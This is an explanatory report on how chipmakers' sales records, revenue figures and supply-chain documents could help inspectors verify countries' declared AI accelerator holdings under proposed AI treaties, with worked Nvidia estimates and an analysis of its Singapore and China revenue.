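# What chipmakers' sales records can show about how many AI accelerators a country holds

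## What sales records exist, and why would inspectors want them?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built to do the many parallel calculations that AI requires. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, an Nvidia H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, and a handful of companies design nearly all of them. Accelerators are also much harder to copy and hide than software, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would have states count them.

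A state joining such an agreement would start with a baseline declaration of how many accelerators it holds and where they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, contains a full draft treaty. Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into a number of Nvidia H100s. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they connect to one another, and serial numbers "where available", and the state would have to update it at least every 90 days. The threshold is low and applies to memory as well as speed, so 17 older Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each would cross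 it, although their combined speed is little more than that of five H100s.

### The chips nobody shows the inspector

An inspector with the register can visit a data center, pick some serial numbers and ask to see the chips. If they are there, the register is right about what it lists, but it may still omit chips stored in a warehouse elsewhere in the country.

The second property is completeness, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as having no undeclared large clusters and no undeclared large uses of declared ones. A hidden cluster could be inside a data center that inspectors already know about or at a separate site. The paper also explains that a state that means to cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check, and careful counting at declared sites does not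 help inspectors find undeclared ones.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked for decades under agreements designed around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the agency learned of secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from national intelligence services. Undeclared accelerators may be even harder to detect than undeclared nuclear facilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect lost or stolen chips to be difficult to find, because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance and only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centers are likely to hold accelerators.

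So inspectors need a second source that the declaring state did not write. Sales records are attractive because someone other than the chip's holder made them, usually before any agreement existed, and for ordinary reasons such as collecting payment or honouring a warranty. Baker gives a small example from Syria, which told the IAEA that certain material was for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents gave its end use as acid filtration. The documents discredited Syria's explanation for goods the agency was already asking about, though they did not lead it to a hidden site.

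A seller's records are a less independent check on a country's declaration when that country has power over the seller. Nvidia is subject to American law, so its records are a fairly good check on a Chinese declaration but a weaker one on an American declaration. The reverse is true of Huawei's records.

### One chip's route to the rack

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no factories, so it orders the chips from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, etches many copies of the chip onto a silicon wafer, and a packaging plant joins each good copy to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from another supplier. These plants keep production-lot records, test results and delivery notes, which together show the maximum number of working chips that can exist. The records contain nothing about the eventual buyer, because the only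 customer at this stage is Nvidia.

Nvidia then sells the chip, often already mounted on a board with its own serial number, and invoices a direct customer, meaning a firm that buys from the chip's designer. This is very often a server builder such as Dell, Supermicro or Foxconn, which assembles chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine. The server builder's build record links the boards' serial numbers to the serial number of the finished server. From here on, firms mostly trade in servers, so an inspector needs the build record to trace a server on an invoice back to the chips inside it.

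The server builder may deliver straight to a cloud company, or it may sell to a distributor, which holds stock and extends credit. The distributor may then sell to a reseller, which deals with the customer. Each seller issues an invoice and a packing list, and the carrier issues a waybill. Records tend to be sparser when a reseller is involved. A reseller can be a small private company that publishes no accounts, and its invoices may give only a model name and a quantity, without serial numbers. If it bought the same model from two suppliers, those invoices alone don't show which supplier's servers went to which customer.

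The end user is the last organisation in the sales chain, the one that installs the chips and runs them or rents them out. A cloud company therefore counts as an end user. It lists its servers in an asset register, usually with the building and often with the rack, and its technicians log repairs. Its customers buy computing time and hold no chips, so a firm that rents accelerators located in another country gains computing power without adding to its own country's stock.

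Each firm along this route knows its own supplier and customer but often little beyond them, so no single firm's records cover the whole path. Some chips are also never sold. Google designs its TPUs and has installed most of them in its own data centers, so those chips have no sales invoices. The closest substitute is the manufacturing partners' records of what they delivered to Google.

### From revenue totals to serial numbers

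The least detailed record is published revenue. A listed company reports its sales every quarter, usually by line of business and region. The figures are in dollars, so a reader has to estimate the number of chips.

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer. Companies keep their full customer lists private. A chip designer's list shows its direct customers, many of whom have already resold the chips.

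Invoices and shipping papers describe single transactions, listing the model, quantity, date, buyer and delivery address. An invoice is evidence of a sale and a waybill is evidence of a shipment, so the two can differ for innocent reasons, such as when a head office pays for equipment that goes to a branch abroad.

A serial-level record identifies each chip, board or server and links it to a sale, a delivery or a repair. It is the only kind of record that an inspector can match against the hardware in a rack. It also guards against double counting. When a distributor and a reseller each report selling a hundred servers, only the serial numbers can show whether there are two hundred servers or the same hundred sold twice.

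Four facts about a chip are easy to confuse: who paid for it, who owns it, where the seller shipped it, and where it is now. Different kinds of records can establish different ones.

| Record | Who paid | Who owns the chip | Where the seller shipped it | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published revenue | Only as regional or business-line totals | No | Only if the company reports by delivery country | No |
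| Customer list | Direct customers | At most the first buyer | No | No |
| Invoice | Yes, for one sale | The buyer in that sale | Often, as a delivery address | No |
| Shipping papers | Sometimes | Not reliably; the recipient may be an agent | Yes, for one journey | No |
| Serial-level record | Yes, if it covers the sale | The owner at the last entry | Yes, if it covers the delivery | Only as of the last entry |

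### Four countries for one order

Regional sales figures cause particular trouble because "region" can mean several things. Suppose a company with its head office in Tokyo buys fifty servers through a subsidiary in Singapore and has the seller deliver them to a data center in Malaysia. The billing location, the country to which the seller addresses its invoice, is Singapore. The headquarters location, the country where the buying company has its head office, is Japan. The ship-to location, the country to which the seller first delivers the goods, is Malaysia. The same order is Singaporean revenue on one basis and Japanese revenue on another, and neither country has ever had the servers. (Nvidia has changed the basis of its own regional figures, so a jump from one year to the next need not reflect any change in where chips went.)

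Two years later the company sells half of the servers to a firm in Indonesia. The original seller's records don't change, because the billing, headquarters and ship-to entries all describe the day of the sale. A baseline declaration covers the servers' present location, which can change at any time without anyone telling the seller. The owner's country can also differ from all of these, for example when a leasing company in a fifth country holds title to the machines.

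Even with a perfect ship-to record, then, inspectors still have to ask the state where the servers that arrived on its territory appear on its register. If any are missing, the state may have a good explanation, such as a resale abroad or a certificate of destruction. Comparing two independent records of the same goods and explaining every mismatch is called reconciliation.

### What the treaty proposals ask of vendors

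Scher and colleagues make the most explicit request for sales records. Their treaty's text obliges states to give inspectors timely access to "records", and an appendix on locating existing chips calls for sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors "covering the previous few years", in enough detail to show which entities bought the chips. The vendors it lists are Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, the startups Cerebras and Groq, and the server builders Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. A state's own authorities would receive complete records and compare them with the clusters that owners have reported, but international inspectors "could conduct spot checks on limited samples of sales data".

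Under the timetable, the authorities rely on these records early. By day 10 they should have found every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, largely through server vendors and their sales networks. By day 100 they should have widened the search to startups and research organisations and found every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues also rate each method by the size of cluster it can help to find. They rate supply chain tracking as very useful to both domestic authorities and international inspectors for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 100 and at 16, the domestic rating drops to "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on", while the international rating stays the same. They don't explain this difference, which is odd because inspectors see only samples and the authorities see everything. Perhaps the international rating reflects how little else inspectors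 have at that scale, where satellite images and power data no longer help. The lower rating seems more believable. Three eight-chip H100 servers are enough to cross the treaty's threshold, and the relevant record for three servers may well be a small reseller's invoice, which is much harder to get than Nvidia's ledger.

Inspectors can spot-check a state's chip register by picking sales from a ledger and looking for those chips on the register. This can reveal chips missing from the register, but only if the ledger includes their sale. If the inspected state supplies the ledger, it could omit the same chips from both records, so inspectors would want a copy directly from the vendor or a second record to compare it with, such as the foundry's deliveries.

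The draft's main argument for sales records is that even a classified government program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible, but the traceable sale may be to a front company in another country. Scher and colleagues themselves think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so they want separate monitoring of the black market.

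Baker and colleagues expect less from paper records. They place financial audits and documents from data-center suppliers among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention. They note that documents can be forged, although forgery is harder when employees have a safe way to report it. Their main mechanisms include a verified chain of custody, in which inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. They concede that chips already in use would be a challenge, but suggest that inspectors could perhaps establish the locations and owners of many of them after the fact. The disagreement with the draft treaty is smaller than it looks. Their scepticism is right about a state's own companies, which a state determined to cheat can pressure to falsify their books, but it applies much less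 to a foreign vendor's records of sales made years ago.

The system Scher and Thiergart describe starts with the owners of chips. Data-center operators would register their chips and where they keep them, sellers would update the registry with the new owner's name at each sale, and inspectors would check a random sample on site. Firms along the supply chain would record when they transfer or store components. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about tracking existing chips, because there are millions and, to their knowledge, no one has tracked them centrally. They hope that political will, new laws and the small number of chip producers would help to locate a significant fraction.

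In Baker's 2023 scheme, which he offers to show feasibility and not as a policy proposal, states report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. The commercial records inspectors would monitor come mostly from earlier in the supply chain. They would check what chip factories buy and what those factories' suppliers sell, looking for materials or chip-making machines that point to hidden production, and would also track purchases of data center equipment. Monitoring factory purchases would help against a secret factory, but it would do little to account for an H100 that left the factory years before the treaty. Inspectors would have to trace that chip through sales records, and the firms that sold it hold those records.

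## How is a chipmaker's revenue turned into a number of chips?

Chipmakers rarely publish the number of accelerators they sold, so analysts estimate it by dividing revenue by price. The most detailed public attempt is the AI Chip Sales dataset by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon.

Nvidia is the easiest case because it discloses the most. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division, which sells all of the company's mainstream AI chips and none of its gaming or self-driving-car chips. It subtracts networking revenue, which comes from the cables and switches that connect chips to one another. The remainder, which Nvidia calls compute, still includes a little software and rented cloud capacity, so Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware. It then splits the hardware revenue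 between chip models, mostly using remarks by Nvidia's executives on earnings calls, and divides each model's part by an estimated average price:

*chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price*

The last step converts the chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For example, analysts think that in 2024 Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, slower chips that it designed for China to comply with American export rules. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak rate, so the million chips come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses theoretical peak rates, and real performance can differ.

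### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's Data Center revenue was $62.3 billion in the three months to 25 January 2026. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand* quotes chief financial officer Colette Kress, who split it into $51.3 billion of compute and $11.0 billion of networking. If 97% of the compute revenue came from hardware, compute hardware revenue was $49.8 billion.

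Most of this money came from Blackwell, the generation of chips that Nvidia began shipping in late 2024 to replace Hopper (the H100 and H200). Suppose, for simplicity, that all of it did. Blackwell has two main models, the B200 and the newer B300. Suppose also that the B300 brought in two-thirds of the revenue, which was about its share of Blackwell revenue in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's price ranges are $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300, with geometric means of about $37,200 and $43,200. Dividing each model's revenue by its mean price gives about 770,000 B300s and 445,000 B200s, or a little over 1.21 million GPUs. Each has roughly 2.5 times an H100's peak rate, so the quarter's sales come to about 3.0 million H100-equivalents.

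Rack deliveries provide a rough check on this estimate. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips for use in racks of 72, so 1.21 million GPUs a quarter would fill about 1,300 racks a week. According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia was delivering over 1,000 racks a week in mid-2025, and the rate was still rising.

The table shows how the count moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

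| Change to the example | GPUs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 million | |
| Both prices at the bottom of their ranges | 1.38 million | +13% |
| Both prices at the top of their ranges | 1.07 million | −12% |
| All revenue from the B200 | 1.34 million | +10% |
| All revenue from the B300 | 1.15 million | −5% |
| 10% of revenue from H200s at $25,600 each | 1.29 million | +6% |
| Networking and software left in | 1.52 million | +25% |

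The assumed price and product mix can also both be wrong. The count for a single quarter would be 1.51 million GPUs if Nvidia had sold only B200s at the lowest price, but 1.02 million if it had sold only B300s at the highest price.

In the H200 row, moving revenue to Hopper chips raises the number of GPUs because they are cheaper, but lowers the total in H100-equivalents by about 4% because they are also slower. The row is probably close to the upper limit for Hopper's share of revenue, since The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the H100 below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by then.

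The largest error in the table comes from skipping the first subtraction, which is easy to do by accident because Nvidia also reports a segment named "Compute & Networking". That segment had revenue of $193.5 billion in fiscal 2026, while Data Center compute revenue was $162.4 billion, so anyone who confused the two would overcount by 19%.

Subtracting networking revenue has also become harder. Networking grew from 11% of Data Center revenue in fiscal 2025 to 16% in fiscal 2026 and about 20% in the quarter to April 2026. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress still gave separate compute and networking figures, but she announced that Nvidia would now divide Data Center revenue by type of customer. The release Nvidia (2026) issued in August has a Data Center total of $89.0 billion but no networking figure.

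Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, again split by customer. If networking was 20% of that, compute was $86 billion, and if it was 25%, compute was $81 billion. At January's average price of about $41,000, the difference is some 130,000 GPUs. An analyst also needs new prices for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which brought in nearly $20 billion of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia also reported strong demand for Vera processors sold on their own. It counts such processors in compute revenue, though they aren't accelerators, so an analyst now has to subtract their sales as well.

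### The price of a GPU inside a rack

This calculation should use the price Nvidia receives for each chip, which can be well below what the end user pays per chip for a working machine. According to one parts breakdown, a complete eight-GPU H100 server sells for 38% more than its GPUs alone. Nvidia's compute revenue includes only part of that premium, because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers and server builders package the rest. A 2023 estimate put servers that Nvidia packaged itself at about 20% of its data-center revenue, which would make the non-GPU parts less than 10% of that revenue.

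Blackwell is harder to price because its most common form is the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the B200 version at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Some of the rack's price counts as networking revenue, and some pays for parts that server builders supply. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which it describes as a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack for the B300 version, or about $53,000 per GPU. Treating Apple's price as typical would give a count of only about 940,000 GPUs for the January quarter.

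### 36, 72 or 144 in the same rack

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the finished component that holds one or more dies together with their memory. An H100 package has one main processing die, but a B200 or B300 has two. People in the industry have normally used "GPU" to mean the package. But in late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, showed a slide with a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. According to the small print, he was counting each package as two GPUs, so the figure meant 3 million packages.

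Product names add to the confusion. A GB200 superchip combines two B200 packages, each with two dies, and an ordinary processor. An NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, and therefore 72 packages and 144 dies. Specialists also mix up these units. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes its method as counting "GPU dies" but gives 72 for the rack, which is the number of packages.

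The choice of unit matters more than any price in the table above. If a state declared packages and an inspector used a sales estimate that counted dies, half of the state's Blackwell chips would seem to be missing. An agreement would have to define the unit, and the package is the better choice because the dies are sealed inside it.

### Quarters, weeks and waiting

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025. Epoch AI divides each fiscal quarter's sales between calendar quarters as if they ran at a constant rate, which puts some chips in the wrong quarter whenever sales are growing. Fiscal quarters can also differ in length. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), Nvidia's fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 has an extra week. The company expects revenue of $130 billion that quarter,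 which is 12% more than in the previous quarter but only about 4% more per week.

The gap between a sale and a running machine is larger. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but these may still need a building, power or other parts. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were operating. For the second figure, it assumed a delay of one quarter, and a longer delay would lower the estimate. Declarations that listed only running clusters could therefore total a fifth less than sales even if nobody hid any chips, so a baseline declaration needs to cover chips in storage too.

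### How the method did against Nvidia's own count

Huang's slide is the best available test of the method. By his figures, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell packages through October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, about 15% too low. The combined total is only 2% too low, but that is partly luck, since the two errors offset each other. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high.

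The Hopper comparison is also partly circular, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's count. Huang had said that the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's own split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion. Blackwell is the fairer test, and an error of 15% is respectable for a method that uses only public information. Huang's figures are round numbers from a presentation, so they may not be exact.

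Epoch AI's stated uncertainty is wider than that. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to about one and a half times the central estimate. It is most confident about Nvidia and least about Amazon. AMD falls in between, because it reports its accelerators together with its ordinary server processors, and an analyst has to guess the split in most quarters.

### Chips without a sale price

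The accelerators that Google and Amazon design for their own use have no ordinary sale price by which to divide revenue. But Google does pay Broadcom, an American chip company, for its TPUs. Broadcom turns Google's design into a physical chip and orders production from TSMC. Its revenue from AI chips and related networking was about $20 billion in its fiscal 2025. Broadcom executives have said that custom accelerators make up about 65% of that, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google.

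Google and Broadcom don't publish the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates it from the cost of the die, the memory, the packaging, and the power parts and assembly. It then adds Broadcom's profit, using a gross margin of about 60%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the TPU v7. Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, which would put the price of the same chip between $10,000 and $14,300.

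The mix of models matters even more. The v6e, a smaller TPU, costs Google about $4,100 by Epoch AI's estimate and the v7 about $12,000, so $12 billion would buy either 2.9 million v6es or a million v7s. Google says little about the mix, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts for it. (Google and Broadcom have also decided to sell TPUs directly to other companies, with deliveries likely to begin in 2026, so Broadcom's revenue will become a weaker guide to what Google itself holds.)

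Amazon's Trainium chips leave fewer financial records. Amazon owns the firm that designs them, Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners reportedly earn far less from the work than Broadcom does from TPUs. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early edition of Epoch AI's method, therefore starts from buildings rather than revenue. It uses satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two sites serving the AI developer Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It assumes that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

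In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million chips had "landed". The estimate was about 1.8 times that number, and the true figure was outside its range. Epoch AI has since cut its count for the two sites to about a million chips, which would be nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total. The original estimate was therefore based on too high a count for the two sites and too low a figure for their share of the total, and the two errors multiplied. The estimate was off by over a million chips even though the researchers knew where the main sites were and had satellite data on them.

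### What the world total says about one country

Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of which chipmakers sold in 2025. The total leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The total also goes out of date quickly. Nvidia's Data Center revenue from late January to late October 2026 was about $272 billion, which would add roughly 13 million H100-equivalents at the January quarter's ratio of revenue to computing power.

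The total number of chips made worldwide is an upper limit on what any one country can hold. If every country declared its stock, the declarations should add up to roughly that total. A shortfall of several million H100-equivalents would show that at least one country had left out many chips, or that many chips had broken or gone into storage.

The total is far too coarse to test a single country's declaration. Even if the figure of 20 million is right to within 10%, which is tighter than most of Epoch AI's own intervals, it could be off by 2 million H100-equivalents in either direction. A secret cluster of 100,000 would be only 0.5% of the total. Subtracting every other country's declaration doesn't help, because the whole error carries over to the remainder. If one country holds 1 million and the others honestly declare 19 million, the remainder could come out anywhere from minus 1 million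 to 3 million.

The total also doesn't show which countries the chips are in. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, but ownership doesn't show where that computing power is located.

The nearest thing to an exception is a chip designed for one country. Analysts could estimate China's H20 purchases in 2024 without regional figures because nearly all the buyers were Chinese. Over $12 billion of H20 revenue, at a price of about $12,000 each, makes roughly a million chips. Even this method can overcount China's purchases, since some H20 buyers are based elsewhere. Jon Peddie Research reports that in mid-2025 Nvidia sold $180 million of H20 stock, or about 15,000 chips, to a customer based outside China.

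## What did Nvidia's Singapore revenue say about where its chips went?

Nvidia also publishes its revenue by country, and for several years the figures seemed to show a large flow of chips into Singapore. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to American regulators, attributes $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, to Singapore for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025. That was up from $2.3 billion two years earlier, and only the United States had a larger share.

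The figure became a political issue in January 2025, after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. American export rules barred Nvidia from selling its fastest accelerators to China, and Bloomberg reported that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought some through intermediaries in Singapore. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House China committee, called for strict licensing of exports to countries such as Singapore unless those countries cracked down on onward shipments. They and others suspected diversion, in which goods sold to one place or user end up with another.

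Nvidia replied that its regional figures were based on billing location. It said many customers had companies in Singapore and used them to buy products destined for the United States and other Western countries. In its annual report, published a few weeks later, it added that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Under this arrangement, one purchasing company pays the suppliers for a whole group and recovers the cost from its sister companies. Nvidia also reported that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of total revenue.

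Singapore's government gave much the same account. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country. His figure is consistent with Nvidia's, which was less than 2%.

### What the 2% leaves open

Two percent of fiscal 2025 revenue is $2.6 billion. Even if all the goods shipped to Singapore were also billed there, at least $21 billion of the $23.7 billion in Singapore billings was for goods that went to other countries. The billing figure was very poor evidence that Singapore was receiving huge numbers of chips. But neither Nvidia nor the minister published a list of the countries that did receive them.

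The low delivery figure is also weak evidence against diversion. A broker could have Nvidia bill a sale to Singapore, take delivery in Malaysia and resell the products to a buyer in China. That sale would count toward the 18% billed to Singapore but not the 2% delivered there. Singapore's authorities clearly thought some diversion was possible, because they charged three men with fraud over server sales in the same month as the minister's statement.

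A small percentage of Nvidia's revenue can pay for many chips. At $25,000 each, the average Hopper price based on Jensen Huang's figures, $2.6 billion would buy about 100,000 GPUs, and the minister's 1% would buy about 50,000. These are upper limits, since some of the money paid for other products. A figure like "less than 2%" is far too imprecise for applying the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

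Nvidia went further in August 2025, when Singapore's share of quarterly revenue had reached 22%. Kress, its chief financial officer, said over 99% of the data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. If she was right, large-scale diversion through Singapore invoices was very unlikely that quarter. But her statement doesn't cover earlier quarters, and customers based in the United States may run their data centers elsewhere.

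### Nvidia's own company in Singapore

Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked about $104 billion of revenue in 2025, more than four times the $23.7 billion that Nvidia billed to customers with Singapore invoice addresses in fiscal 2025. The larger figure measures what the subsidiary sold, not purchases billed to Singapore.

Suppose the subsidiary sells servers to a company in Texas and has them delivered to Ohio. The sale counts as a Singapore company's revenue in the subsidiary's accounts and as American revenue in the group's regional table, but no servers go to Singapore. Nvidia's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), explains that a subsidiary's revenue can also include sales to sister companies, which the group removes when it combines the accounts. The $104 billion equals about 48% of the group's revenue for fiscal 2026, but this reflects how Nvidia has organised its companies and doesn't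 mean that Singapore received, paid for or owns half of Nvidia's chips.

### Fiscal 2025, counted twice

Nvidia stopped listing Singapore separately in November 2025 and now includes it in "Other". In its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 26 October, the company began to report revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and it recalculated earlier periods the same way. *Segment Information* (2026), a note to Nvidia's fiscal 2026 accounts, says the change gives "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue".

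The recalculation makes it possible to compare the same year on both bases.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing location | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | in "Other" | |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

Both columns describe the same sales, but the American figure rose by 26% and the Chinese figure by 46%. The columns assign at least $27 billion of revenue, a fifth of the total, to different countries, even though no chips moved.

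The comparison partly supports Nvidia's account of Singapore. "Other" now includes every customer with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China, and it totals $4.4 billion. So at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore came from companies with headquarters in one of those three places. Nvidia doesn't publish the split between them. The $7.9 billion added to China's total might have come mostly from Chinese companies with invoice addresses in Singapore, or from ones that Nvidia had billed in Taiwan, the United States or elsewhere.

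Revenue from China fell by 21% in fiscal 2026, to $19.7 billion, when both years are counted on the headquarters basis. Comparing that $19.7 billion with the fiscal 2025 figure of $17.1 billion from the old series gives a false increase of 15%.

### The buyer's head office

Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be in a different country, whether it assigns revenue by the buyer's invoice address or head office. A company can send its servers to another continent without changing either.

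The headquarters is also usually not the end user's. In its 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia specifies that it uses the head offices of direct customers. If Quanta, a Taiwanese server builder, buys GPUs and delivers the finished racks to Virginia, the revenue counts as Taiwanese. If Dell sells a server to a bank in India, Nvidia's part of the sale counts as American. And if a Singaporean firm such as Megaspeed, which American officials have investigated over possible diversion, buys from a Taiwanese builder, the sale adds nothing to Nvidia's Singapore revenue.

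| Revenue by headquarters, $ billion | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 14.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 12.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Other | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 81.6 | 96.2 |

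These figures are implausible as a record of where Nvidia's products went. "Other", which includes Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and all of Southeast Asia, made up 2% of sales in fiscal 2026, while Taiwan made up 20%. "Other" is small because few large direct customers have their head offices in those countries.

Between the two latest quarters in the table, revenue from Taiwanese companies more than doubled, from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from American companies fell by $3.7 billion. Most likely, Taiwanese server builders placed a larger share of the orders for data centers in other countries, since Taiwan can't plausibly have filled that many new data centers in one summer.

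The old basis was better in one respect, because it drew attention to Singapore. The revenue was unexpectedly large for a small country, so outsiders had reason to ask where the goods had gone, and Nvidia then released a delivery figure that it might otherwise have kept private. The new table names only three places and reveals much less, though it may well be more useful to investors who want to know which national economies Nvidia depends on. An inspector would want a third table, by ship-to location, and Nvidia's "less than 2%" delivery figure for Singapore shows that it can calculate one.

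### What is in the China line

Nvidia's revenue figure for China covers all of its products, including gaming cards, workstation graphics, car computers and networking equipment as well as data-center GPUs. Nvidia doesn't divide any country's revenue by product, so the figure doesn't show how many accelerators China bought openly.

Nvidia said it sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025, but its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter reported $2.8 billion of revenue from China by billing location. When the company recalculated the figure by headquarters a year later, it was $4.0 billion. Dividing that $4.0 billion by the H20's price of about $12,000 would have given more than 300,000 chips for a quarter in which Nvidia said it sold none there. In the following quarter it sold only about $50 million of H20s, according to a summary of its earnings call.

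Revenue from China can also include sales of accelerators that are not in China. Lenovo has its headquarters in Hong Kong and sells servers around the world, so the GPUs it buys from Nvidia may end up in Europe. Offshore purchases by Chinese companies seem to have grown. Assigning revenue by customers' headquarters instead of their billing location raised the fiscal 2024 figure for China by about 20%, from $10.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and the fiscal 2025 figure by 46%. These are net changes, and they include purchases by resellers as well as by companies that use the goods themselves.

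The quarter to July 2026 is harder to interpret. Nvidia's forecast for that quarter included no data-center compute revenue from China, yet companies headquartered there accounted for $7.9 billion of its revenue. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centers, which it now calls Edge Computing, was $7.2 billion. Even if Chinese companies had bought every gaming card, workstation card and car computer Nvidia sold, at least $0.7 billion of the $7.9 billion would have come from data-center products. The real amount is surely higher, because other countries buy gaming cards too. If Chinese companies accounted for half of Edge Computing revenue, for example, they also bought $4.3 billion of data-center products.

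That money could have paid for networking equipment, for GPUs that a Chinese server builder sold abroad, or for accelerators that a Chinese company runs outside China. It could also include sales within China that Nvidia had left out of a cautious forecast. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the quarter to October 2026. The number of accelerators in China could differ by more than 100,000 depending on what the money paid for, which the regional table doesn't show.

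### The Taiwan footnote

In a footnote to its regional revenue table for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its Data Center revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

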